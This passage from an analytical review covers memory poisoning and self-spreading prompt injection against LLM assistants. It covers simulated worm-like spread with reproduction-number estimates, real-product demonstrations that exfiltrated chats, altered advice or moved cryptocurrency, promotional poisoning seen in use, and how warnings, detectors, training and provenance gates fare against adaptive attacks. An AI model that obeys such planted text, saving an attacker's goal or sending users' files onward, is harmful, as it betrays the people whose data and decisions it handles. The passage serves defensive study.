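The groups had 7.6 members on average, so 38% corresponds to roughly three assistants, including any that read the attacker's own file.

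Many chains were still going when the simulation ended, so the researchers also estimated how often a chain would continue from one hop to the next. The estimates were 98% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 93% for gpt-oss-120b, 84% for Kimi K2.6 and 71% for Luna. At Luna's rate, about half of the chains would stop within two hops, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50.

Assistants usually saved the goal after reading an affected document. Luna saved it after 69% of such readings and DeepSeek V4 Pro after all of them. The researchers found no measurable loss of the goal from memory over 15 time steps. More of the loss happened when assistants wrote new documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b included the goal in 83–86% of new documents, and Luna and Kimi included it about half as often. Unaffected assistants therefore read many documents that contained no attack text.

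Goals that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records spread less well. In one run per group with only such goals, the share of runs that reached hop 2 fell from 57% to 33% for Luna and from 67% to 42% for Kimi. It fell less for gpt-oss-120b, from 92% to 78%, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 93% to 89%.

The attack also disclosed documents. With each model, at least 96% of affected assistants sent one or more documents to the attacker's service.

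### When the assistants carry the text alone

The researchers tested a version without the outside service on only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026). In 30 unseen groups, with two runs each, the attack affected at least one assistant in 38% of runs. It reached hop 2 in 30%, hop 3 in 12% and hop 4 in 5%. On average, 21% of assistants saved both the goal and the instructions for passing it on.

The corresponding figure with the service was 71% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but some of that difference may come from using different models. The hop rates are also not directly comparable, because the test without the service counted an assistant only if it had saved both parts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* doesn't test any model under both conditions, so it is uncertain how much the service contributed.

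Without the service, the text mostly disappeared because assistants left it out. Assistants with the text in memory omitted it from 32% of new documents at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two. The surviving copies were fairly accurate, and 72–80% of them kept the instructions word for word. The later figures are based on few documents, since only 14 copies survived at the second hop and 5 at the third.

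The type of work may also affect the spread. The text reached hop 2 in five of the ten healthcare runs but only one of the ten personal-productivity runs, though these samples are small. The researchers suggest that planted text fits naturally into structured briefings.

The researchers regard these results as a lower bound, because a larger search might find attack text that survives better. Their own limited search found nothing better than the text it started with.

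The researchers argue that even with the service, the assistant does the essential copying. The logs show that it wrote the goal and the upload instructions into a new document from memory before it contacted the service, which supports their claim that the attack spreads through memory. But the service replaced an incomplete copy with a complete one at every hop, so the main results don't show how well assistants can pass on the full attack on their own.

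### Why spread grows or dies out

How far an attack spreads depends on how many new assistants each affected assistant passes it to, on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R.

Suppose Alice's assistant writes four documents before someone finds the planted text and clears its memory. One unaffected assistant reads each document. Half of the documents contain a usable copy, and a reader saves such a copy 60% of the time:

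R = 4 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2

If someone finds the text after only two documents, R is 0.6. Each round of spread multiplies the expected number of newly affected assistants by R:

| Round | New assistants if R = 1.2 | New assistants if R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.006 |

With R below one, each round is smaller on average than the one before. An average of 0.006 in the tenth round means that at most about 6 outbreaks in 1,000 get that far. The expected total, including Alice's assistant, is:

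1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above one. When R is 1.2, each of Alice's four documents has a 30% chance of affecting a new assistant, so there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of them does. If documents succeed or fail independently, about 60% of outbreaks with this R eventually die out. The others grow until unaffected assistants become scarce. Once half of a group is affected, a document reaches an unaffected assistant only half as often, and R falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

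Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned. The attack text normally scored 1.94 out of 10, so agents recalled other memories instead, and it died out after three turns. When the researchers added words that made the model score it 10, it reached every agent, in about 5 turns with 10 agents and 11 turns with 50.

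Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply similar reasoning to unsafe plans that pass between agents. An agent doesn't spread such a plan just by seeing it, and the problem grows only if agents adopt the plan and pass it on faster than correction stops them. The experiments test whether agents adopt an unsafe plan, but not whether it then spreads through several agents in turn.

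Some published values of R are projections. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues calculated an R of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 by multiplying the model's 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts per round. That figure covers one round, whereas R in the example above covers the whole time an assistant remains affected. They acknowledge that real spread would be slower, because their test chats lacked the usual traffic and human observers who might intervene.

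### Larger groups and the result for GPT-5.6 Luna

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured R in three larger simulated groups, each with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran each group once per model, starting with three poisoned files held by three different assistants. The outside service again repaired the attack text. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna, 77–97% with Kimi K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models.

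These runs had three poisoned files, although the paper's conclusion attributes the reach of 60–100% to a single one. In the 36 smaller groups, which did begin with one file, Luna's average reach was 38%.

It is also unclear whether Luna produced chains of eight hops, though such chains apparently occurred. The abstract credits Luna with them, and an appendix gives a range of three to eight hops for its three runs. But a later part of the same appendix attributes the longest chain, of eight hops, to Kimi K2.6, although the earlier part gives Kimi a maximum of seven.

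Assistants affected in the first 15 time steps each affected an average (R) of 1.32 others with Luna, 1.57 with gpt-oss-120b, 1.59 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.12 with Kimi. Kimi's average would be about 1.4 without one assistant that affected 19 others. For assistants affected in steps 16 to 30, R was below one with every model because fewer unaffected assistants remained. The researchers don't report R for the version without the service.

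Assistants differed greatly in how many others they affected. Across the 12 runs, 53% of affected assistants affected nobody else, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the spread. In one DeepSeek V4 Pro run, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. It affected 14 assistants directly, and these, along with the assistants they went on to affect, made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another run, an assistant read a poisoned file without saving the attacker's goal. Three other assistants read the same file later, and the chains of spread that began with them produced 25 of the 28 cases. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak if affected files remain in use.

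The researchers designed these groups so that an attack would not die out at once or reach everyone too easily. Between 65% and 80% of assistants were within three hops of one that held a poisoned file, and at least two separate files could reach each assistant. The results come from well-connected groups and may overstate the spread among people who rarely exchange files.

### How realistic the assumptions are

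The main attack works only if assistants may send documents to an unfamiliar outside service. The researchers point out that OpenClaw's web tool can contact any public address by default. This is imperfect evidence, because fetching a web page is different from uploading a document, and the published attack text uses a system command for the upload. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from 50 OpenClaw configuration files that users had made public, taken from backups and active installations. None of the files restricted system commands or ran them in isolation. But OpenClaw is open-source software that people set up themselves, and an employer that manages its staff's assistants could block unknown addresses.

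A more serious weakness is that the simulated users hand over files on schedule and never object to what is in them. The only attack text the researchers published, for gpt-oss-120b, adds a conspicuous section of instructions to each document. A real author might delete it, or a recipient might ask why it was there. But people who let an assistant write and summarise their documents may not read them closely. The experiment can't measure how often a person would stop the spread.

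The pattern of file sharing seems to matter less. In the 36 smaller groups, the share of assistants affected had almost no correlation with features such as group size or the number of sharing partners. With Luna and Kimi, however, the attack affected none of the assistants in some groups and all of them in others, even when the groups had similar workloads.

The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model. An AI agent, with some human guidance, revised the instructions until more than half of the development runs reached hop 2. The table shows the effort this took. Its costs cover only use of the target model, not the agent that ran the search.

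| Target model | Development runs | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 109 | $1.71 | Reached the target |
| Kimi K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | Reached the target |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 932 | $89.44 | Reached the target |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | Reached the target |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | Stopped because of cost |

The published rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows which model the victims use and keeps trying until the attack works. The main results also cover only the four models for which the search succeeded. Colleagues may use assistants with different models, but the researchers did not test mixed groups or try attack text on a model other than the one it was tuned for. A chain might break whenever a document reached an assistant with a different model.

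The tuning was cheap, though, and a determined attacker could spend far more than $200. The researchers also didn't try the strongest models. *Mind Viruses* gives some reason to expect more resistance from them, since the stronger Claude models in that study tended to reject self-spreading ideas without being warned. When the researchers stopped the search for Grok 4.6, about 20% of runs were reaching hop 2. Luna had reached only about 10% after a similar number of runs, so the unfinished search is not evidence that Grok 4.6 would resist a longer one.

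## Demonstrations on real products and attempts seen in use

Security researchers have planted text in several products that people already use, and in two of them the text changed what the assistant did for another account. Businesses and criminals have also tried to leave text where other people's assistants will read it. The demonstrations are good evidence that an attack can work on a real product, but they don't show how often anyone attempts one. The few reports of real attempts show little about how often they succeed.

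### From one chat member to another

Patlan and colleagues ran simulations and also tested Continua and ElizaOS, two assistants that can join a group chat and serve several members at once. They added both to their own Discord server and operated all the accounts themselves, so no outsider was harmed.

In the Continua test, one account planted a rule about how the assistant should handle requests. When a second account asked for a reminder, Continua created one containing the attacker's link. A user would have little reason to distrust the link, because it would come from their own assistant in a reminder they had requested. Continua had safeguards to stop one member's instructions from carrying over to another, but the researchers overcame them.

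In the ElizaOS test, the assistant transferred real ether, a cryptocurrency, to another user's account. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment sent to the wrong supplier.

Like the simulations, the tests don't show whether the rule would carry over to a new conversation. The reminder, however, is saved and brings the attacker's link back later.

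The case study gives no success rate. The researchers also controlled every user account in the chat. On a real server, other members might see a strange message to the assistant and object, though they could easily miss it in a busy channel. It is unclear whether either developer has since changed its product.

### Planted text that stayed with one user

In the other well-documented demonstrations, the planted text affected the same person who had opened the web page, shared the file or installed the software.

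The security researcher Johann Rehberger published an early demonstration in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. A user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and instructions on the page made it save a new memory. From then on, the Mac app sent everything the user typed and every reply to Rehberger's server. It did this by requesting an invisible image from a web address that contained the text of the conversation.

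OpenAI had known about the image trick since April 2023 and had partly blocked it in the web version of ChatGPT, but the Mac app still allowed it. Memory made the leak much worse because the instruction came back in every new conversation. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) explains that the instruction didn't reach other users because ChatGPT used its memories only in later conversations with the same user.

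In Rehberger's attack, ChatGPT saved the memory during the conversation. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes an attack on the software that summarises a conversation afterwards. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon's Nova Premier model (2025) using Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developing agents. At the end of each session, Bedrock uses a language model to write a summary, which it can keep for up to a year. Bedrock adds this summary to the system prompt in later sessions.

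The attacker's web page listed national parks and their nearest airports, and it also contained hidden text. When the user asked the assistant to read the page, it answered normally, because the hidden text was meant for the model that would later summarise the conversation. The text imitated the markers around the conversation, which made it look like one of the summariser's own instructions, and the summariser included it in the summary. Several days later, the user asked the assistant to book a flight, and it made the booking and sent the details to the attacker. The user saw nothing unusual in either session.

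Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so the text could affect only the person who supplied the web address. Bedrock stores summaries under a memory ID, which developers typically assign to one user. If a developer gave a whole team the same ID, the poisoned summary would presumably enter every member's sessions, but Unit 42 didn't test this.

When the security company Radware reported its *ZombieAgent* demonstration to OpenAI in September 2025, ChatGPT already had two restrictions against such attacks. It couldn't use its memory in a chat where it was already using a connected service such as Gmail, and it wouldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. Zvika Babo of Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail.

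Babo put instructions in a file, and when the user shared it, ChatGPT saved two rules to its memory. One made it look for a particular email from the attacker before every reply and follow the instructions in it. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The first rule only pointed to the email, so a user who inspected the saved memories would find an odd rule but not the harmful instructions. The attacker could presumably change those instructions by sending a new email. In another test, Babo changed a stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice.

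Radware also describes how the attack could spread to other people, but this part didn't use memory. ChatGPT sent addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker, whose server emailed the same malicious message to each one.

### MemoryTrap and the claim that it spreads between users

In 2026, Cisco researchers published an attack called MemoryTrap on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps notes about each project in a memory file, and the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of that file into the system prompt.

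The attack began when a developer asked Claude to set up a project from an untrusted source. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, and the developer agreed. During the installation, a malicious script overwrote the memory files of all the developer's projects. The script also changed Claude Code's general settings to add planted text to every prompt, and turned automatic memory back on if the developer had disabled it.

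Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless rule that every reply should begin with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to access another. Claude recommended putting the key in the project's source code, advised against safer methods and gave no warning.

This attack requires more access than the others, because the script has to run on the developer's computer before it can change the memory. A script with that access could also steal files directly. Poisoning the memory lets the attacker's influence last longer, since deleting the malicious project wouldn't clean the memory files of the other projects. It also makes the attacker's advice appear to come from Claude.

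Cisco's researchers list the spread of insecure practices to teammates as a possible consequence of such an attack. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that a poisoned memory might quickly reach another user's chat. But the published demonstration involved one developer's files, so it did not show the spread between users that the interview's title describes.

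The planted text could still harm a teammate indirectly, without entering that teammate's memory files. If the developer followed Claude's advice and shared the code, everyone with access to the project could read the key.

### What the vendors changed

| Product | Vendor's response | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Mac, 2024 | OpenAI blocked the image route that carried conversations to the attacker | A web page could still make ChatGPT save a false memory |
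| Bedrock Agents, 2025 | Amazon pointed to existing filters that developers can switch on | Attacks on agents without those filters |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December, 81 days after the first report | Radware doesn't say |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 | Scripts running under the user's account could still change the memory files |

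OpenAI treated false memories as less serious than stolen data. Rehberger's first report showed only that a website could plant memories, and according to Embrace The Red, OpenAI closed it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later he reported that the same method could leak every conversation, and OpenAI fixed the leak in September.

Blocking the image route doesn't stop a false memory from doing harm without a leak, for example by misdirecting a supplier's payment.

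Amazon told Unit 42 that the attack was easy to prevent with Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks, which the researchers had left off. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack and doesn't consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock. Unit 42 doesn't report testing the attack with those protections on.

Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the computer's user, and any script that runs under the user's account, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This makes some sense on a personal computer, where the person who approves a package also takes the risk. With shared memory, one user could approve a package whose planted text later affects another user, who had no chance to check the package.

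Cisco expects Anthropic's change to reduce the risk significantly but publishes no test of the new version. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article for the security non-profit OWASP, a Cisco researcher calls the change the right fix for this attack but warns that other agents may still trust their stored text too readily. The researcher belongs to the team that found MemoryTrap, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the results.

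### Businesses that ask assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence that people outside research try to influence assistants' memories comes from Microsoft (2026). Many websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which is possible because most major assistants accept a request as part of a web address. Microsoft found that some companies had added a second request, which told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

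The planted text arrives in the user's message, not in a web page that the assistant reads, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside data could save it. To avoid that, the model would have to work out that the user had clicked a button for a summary and did not want to change its memory.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct promotional prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft published contained an instruction to treat a website as an authority, but the most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising.

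The researchers counted distinct prompts, so one that appeared in a single email counted as much as one that appeared in thousands. They didn't report how many people clicked the links. The count could have missed prompts behind buttons on web pages if nobody had emailed the links.

A prompt succeeds only if someone clicks the link and the assistant then saves, retrieves and acts on the text. Microsoft did not measure any of these steps across the 50 prompts. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

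In a successful demonstration by Microsoft, the assistant listed a fictional website among its saved memories as a trusted source. Microsoft's post also includes a hypothetical story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation, although the post introduces its field evidence with the words "this isn't a thought experiment".

An entry that does get into memory could still affect a model's answers. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models often used the false memories they retrieved. But those memories were about the users themselves, so the result may not apply to a statement that a company is trustworthy.

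Companies need little skill to try this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET that lets a website owner add such buttons. Their promoters advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers, similar to the methods companies have long used to try to rank higher in search results. The fact that the tools are free and easy to use helps explain why so many different businesses tried the technique. It also makes a company's use of the technique weak evidence that it works.

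Each click affects the memory of the person who clicked, and Microsoft reports no case involving a team's shared memory. In the post, Microsoft also recommends its own Defender security products for finding these links, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Text left for coding assistants

In May 2026, attackers published more than 34 malicious software packages that steal passwords and other secrets from developers. Socket, which sells protection against such packages, named the campaign TrapDoor. The Hacker News (2026), citing Socket's findings, reports that some of the packages also planted instruction files for the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor. The files contained hidden instructions to run a supposed security scan, which would collect the developer's secrets and send them to the attackers.

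The attackers also tried to get such files to other developers by opening pull requests in popular open-source projects, including LangChain and Langflow, two tools for building AI applications. Santos de Moura and Güler had considered this route. Of the observed attacks, it comes closest to one person's stored text changing another person's assistant.

Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether such files could get through the normal contribution process. The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted one or that any assistant obeyed the hidden text.

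The packages also contained ordinary malicious code that searched for secrets without an assistant's help, so even a confirmed theft wouldn't prove that the text had worked. An investigator would need a record of the assistant's actions to tell whether the assistant or the code had sent the secrets.

### How common the attacks are

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, published in November, O'Flaherty (2026) reports an assessment that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly. Microsoft had suggested in February that promotional attempts were already widespread. Both views can be right if "attackers" means criminals, because the attempts Microsoft found all came from legitimate businesses. But it found only 31 such businesses, which is weak evidence that even promotional attempts are widespread.

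Most of the people O'Flaherty quotes work for companies that sell security products or services. Such companies usually benefit when customers take a threat more seriously, so the modest estimate of current use is unlikely to be sales talk. However, it is still a judgement by people in the industry rather than a measurement.

The article's background includes a warning from another security company, Forcepoint. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the publication behind it as a threat model. A threat model sets out how an attack could work, so the publication shouldn't be counted as a report of attacks in use.

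Memory poisoning may also be happening unnoticed. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty that a planted fact may take effect weeks later. By then, the user may have forgotten the document or web page it came from.

Simulations give this concern some support. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. In some, the agent's behaviour drifted slowly, and in others the planted text took effect only after a trigger. Checks that examined one step at a time could miss both kinds until their effects appeared in later interactions. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) points out that such constructed attacks can't show how common real ones are.

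Investigators also need to know where a suspicious memory came from. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the software company Vectorize, says he wants to be able to tell whether the text arrived through a connected service, a tool's response or someone inside the organisation.

None of these demonstrations and field reports includes a confirmed case in which text stored for one user harmed another user in ordinary use. Some cases may remain private, since a company that finds one has little reason to publish it. How much the lack of public cases tells us depends on how often a real case would become known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each real case has a 1% chance of being recognised and made public, independently of the others. The chance that no case becomes public is then:

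- With 50 real cases: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61
- With 500 real cases: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

On that assumption, the lack of public cases would be strong evidence against 500 incidents but weak evidence against 50. Nobody knows the real chance of detecting an incident, and if it were 0.1%, all 500 would remain hidden about 61% of the time. We should be uncertain because detection is difficult, but that difficulty isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist. Criminals may also have little need for memory poisoning while ordinary malicious packages can steal the same secrets more directly.

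Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Radware, Microsoft and Socket. Others could check some of the demonstrations. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced Radware's attack, and Anthropic changed Claude Code after Cisco's report. Claims about how common the attacks are depend more on trusting the companies, since outsiders can't inspect the email traffic or customer data behind them.

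Security companies are also unlikely to find cases of unintentional contamination, because they involve no malicious package or suspicious link. If someone noticed that Bob's patient count was wrong, the hospital would probably correct the report without asking what another user had told the assistant.

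## Tests of defences that keep stored text from acting as an instruction

Models have no built-in barrier between instructions and other text, so developers have tried to add one through prompt wording, training, and software that checks actions before they happen. Many of their tests plant a command in the current input. But stored text is harder to handle, because the assistant may have rewritten it as its own note by the time it has any effect.

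### Marking outside text in the prompt

The cheapest defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues added four defences of this kind to the assistants in their storage tests:

- **Simple warning:** the system prompt tells the assistant not to save memories because outside content asks it to.
- **Optimised warning:** an automatic search rewrites the warning repeatedly to stop attacks that evade it.
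- **Marking:** tags around outside text call it untrusted, and a strict reminder forbids saving memories from it.
- **Both:** the simple warning together with marking.

They tested each defence against their original attack and against a version that their search adapted to the prompt containing the defence. The table shows the percentage of false conversational memories each model stored. The second figure in a cell is for the adapted attack.

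| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 97 → 93 | 0 → 3 | 70 → 84 | 16 → 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 95 → 90 | 1 → 15 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 21 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95 | 87 → 99 | 6 → 65 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 89 → 97 | 0 → 25 | 79 → 67 | 68 → 56 |

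An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the higher figure in each cell matters more. By that measure, the optimised warning was best for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but Kimi still stored 65% of the false memories. Marking reduced Kimi's rate to 5% but hardly helped DeepSeek. A developer would have to test the defences on their particular model before choosing one, and test again after changing models.

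The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, which suggests that the search had not found the strongest attack. A longer search might therefore raise some of the low figures. The two warnings did not stop the assistants from saving what users directly asked them to save. Pulipaka and colleagues do not report the same check for marking.

These figures cover only what happens when text is saved. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested marking a note as untrusted when it is retrieved from memory. They gave an unnamed advanced model OpenClaw's security warning and a stored note inside OpenClaw's tags for untrusted text. The note came from an email and contained an attacker's web address. The user then asked the model to set up the daily health check described in the email. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created a scheduled task that would report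 to the attacker's address.

This was a hard case for marking because the user had asked for what the email contained, so a model could treat the note purely as data and still take the address from it. The trials also covered only one scenario, so 95% is not a general failure rate.

### Detectors that look for planted text

Software can also scan text before the assistant reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on MPBench. The researchers separated attacks with detectable signals, such as an order to remember something, from attacks that looked like ordinary facts, past work or procedures.

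| Defence | Attacks caught | With detectable signals | Without them | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a much larger model as its guard, did best. If a company's assistants read 10,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned, PromptArmor at its tested rates would flag about seven of the poisoned documents and about 100 harmless ones, and each poisoned document it missed could leave a lasting note in memory.

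Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection of attacks without clear signals rose from 18% to 47%, but the share of harmless inputs it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%. PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than before. The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false network policy can look exactly like a real one. PIGuard's improvement suggests that training can help somewhat, though no version caught even half of these attacks.

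### Training the model to rank its sources

Training can teach a model to separate instructions from data by default, instead of relying on a prompt that tells it to. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritise system-level instructions over what users supply. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a training dataset meant to improve how well frontier models follow this hierarchy.

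StruQ trains a model to separate two fields in its input, one for trusted instructions and one for data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), special reserved markers separate the fields, and the software removes these markers from incoming text so that outsiders cannot forge them. The training examples include data with planted commands, which the model learns to ignore, following only the instruction field.

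SecAlign adds training on pairs of replies to the same poisoned input. In each pair, one reply does the user's task and the other obeys the attacker, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta-SecAlign applies the method to larger models, and *LocalAlign* (May 2026) still treated it as the leading defence of this kind.

These methods work well against familiar attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, the public benchmark that MURMUR also drew on, the attack success rate for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. Its score on legitimate tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. For Llama 4 Scout (2025), the attack success rate fell from 4.9% to 1.2% and the task score from 56.7% to 54.6%.

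These defences do much worse against adaptive attacks, which revise the planted text until it works. According to *May I have your Attention?*, hand-written attacks hardly ever succeeded against StruQ models in 2025, but computer-optimised attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. *SecPO* (October 2026) compares a new training method with Meta-SecAlign, using three adaptive attacks that were not part of the new method's training. On Qwen3.6-27B, these attacks succeeded in 92.6% of cases with what appears to be Meta-SecAlign's training, and in 9.2% with the new method. So the kind of training that kept attack success to 2.2% on a standard benchmark may have offered almost no protection against an attacker who kept trying.

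The new method is a large improvement and left the model about as useful as an undefended one, but the figures come from the method's developers. In September, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against a series of increasingly resistant targets and found that frontier models and leading defences remained vulnerable. The attacking model also worked on targets it had never trained against.

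Training models to resist prompt attacks can also have side effects. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this training to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests or reason less. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, cites evaluations in which such training reduced general ability and gave little protection against adaptive attacks.

How well these defences protect memory depends largely on where the software puts the retrieved note. StruQ and SecAlign can help only if the note goes into the data field. HERMES and Bedrock Agents put saved text into the system prompt, where a model that has learned the instruction hierarchy should give it more authority than the user's messages. Better training on that hierarchy could therefore make the model more likely to follow a planted note.

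### Fixing the plan outside the model

A developer can limit what a model is able to do instead of relying on it to resist instructions in stored text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that takes the agent's plan only from the user's trusted request. Text that the agent reads later can supply a value, such as a date or an address, but cannot add a step. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email, a command inside the email cannot add a payment, because the plan doesn't include one. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and restricts where it may go.

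This defence works as long as the system knows where each value came from, but saving text to memory can erase that information. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future, and the agent condenses the page into a note that describes the workflow as the user's. The note leaves out both the suspicious wording and the fact that a stranger wrote it. When the agent retrieves the note, a system that trusts the user's history will also trust the stranger's instruction.

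The researchers tested this using six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to write the memory notes. In tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 96–100% of the notes presented outside text as the user's own history, workflow or confirmation, but far fewer led immediately to a harmful action. With Qwen2.5-3B (2024), 99% of the notes hid their source, but only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded. Counting only harmful actions would have made this memory look fairly safe.

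### A record that survives rewriting

To keep the source attached, Xu and colleagues built a memory firewall called PPMF. The surrounding software, not the model, records where each piece of text came from, in fields that the model cannot edit. The fields use a fixed order of trust:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

When a note combines several sources, each claim q in it gets no more authority than the least trusted source behind it:

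authority(q) ≤ min(authority(source₁), …, authority(sourceₙ))

A summary can therefore keep a stranger's sentence but cannot raise its authority. Only a recorded event, such as the user pressing a confirmation button, can do that, so writing "the user confirmed this" in a note does not give the sentence more authority.

Before the agent acts, PPMF finds the memories the action is based on, for instance by matching the account number in a payment. If several match, it uses the trust level of the least trusted one. Memories from external text are enough for reading and searching, but opening a saved workflow requires memories from user history. Sending, deleting, buying and changing a password all require a user's confirmation for the same target.

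The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of honest tasks that the agent completed. The content filter blocks notes that contain text such as web addresses or payment terms. Qwen2.5-14B (2024) wrote the memories for the first two rows.

| Test | Attacks and honest tasks | No defence | Content filter | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 30 and 12 | 93% / 100% | 20% / 50% | 0% / 100% |
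| Cases based on AgentDojo | 96 and 24 | 49% / 4% | 28% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Small test website | 20 and 5 | 100% / 100% | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Recorded agent runs, with 20 distracting memories | 629 and 97 | 100% / 100% | 52% / 77% | 0% / 99% |

Much of PPMF's perfect score follows from the design of the test. The gate requires a recorded confirmation for risky actions, and the test supplied one for the honest tasks but not for the attacks. The results therefore mainly show that the software applies its rule correctly, and are little evidence of how often real users would have to confirm an action. In the second row, the agent completed only one of the 24 honest tasks without a defence and all of them with PPMF. A gate alone can't explain that difference, which must also reflect what the two systems kept in memory.

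The comparisons with partial versions of the firewall are more informative. When the notes described their sources in words but there was no gate, attacks on the invented cases succeeded 97% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, compared with 87% for ordinary notes. A gate without reliable source records blocked every attack in these cases, but also every honest task. Asking a model to work out the source from the wording didn't help either. On the recorded runs, a strict version blocked all honest tasks and a permissive one let 98% of attacks through.

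An agent using PPMF can fail honest tasks when its records or search results are incomplete. When the researchers removed the source from 20% of records, the agent completed 81% of honest tasks. When they added distracting memories and the search returned only ten memories, it completed 79%, because the search often missed the user's confirmation. No attack succeeded in either case. Forged records do let attacks through. When 10% of confirmations were false, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

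### Counting everything the model has read

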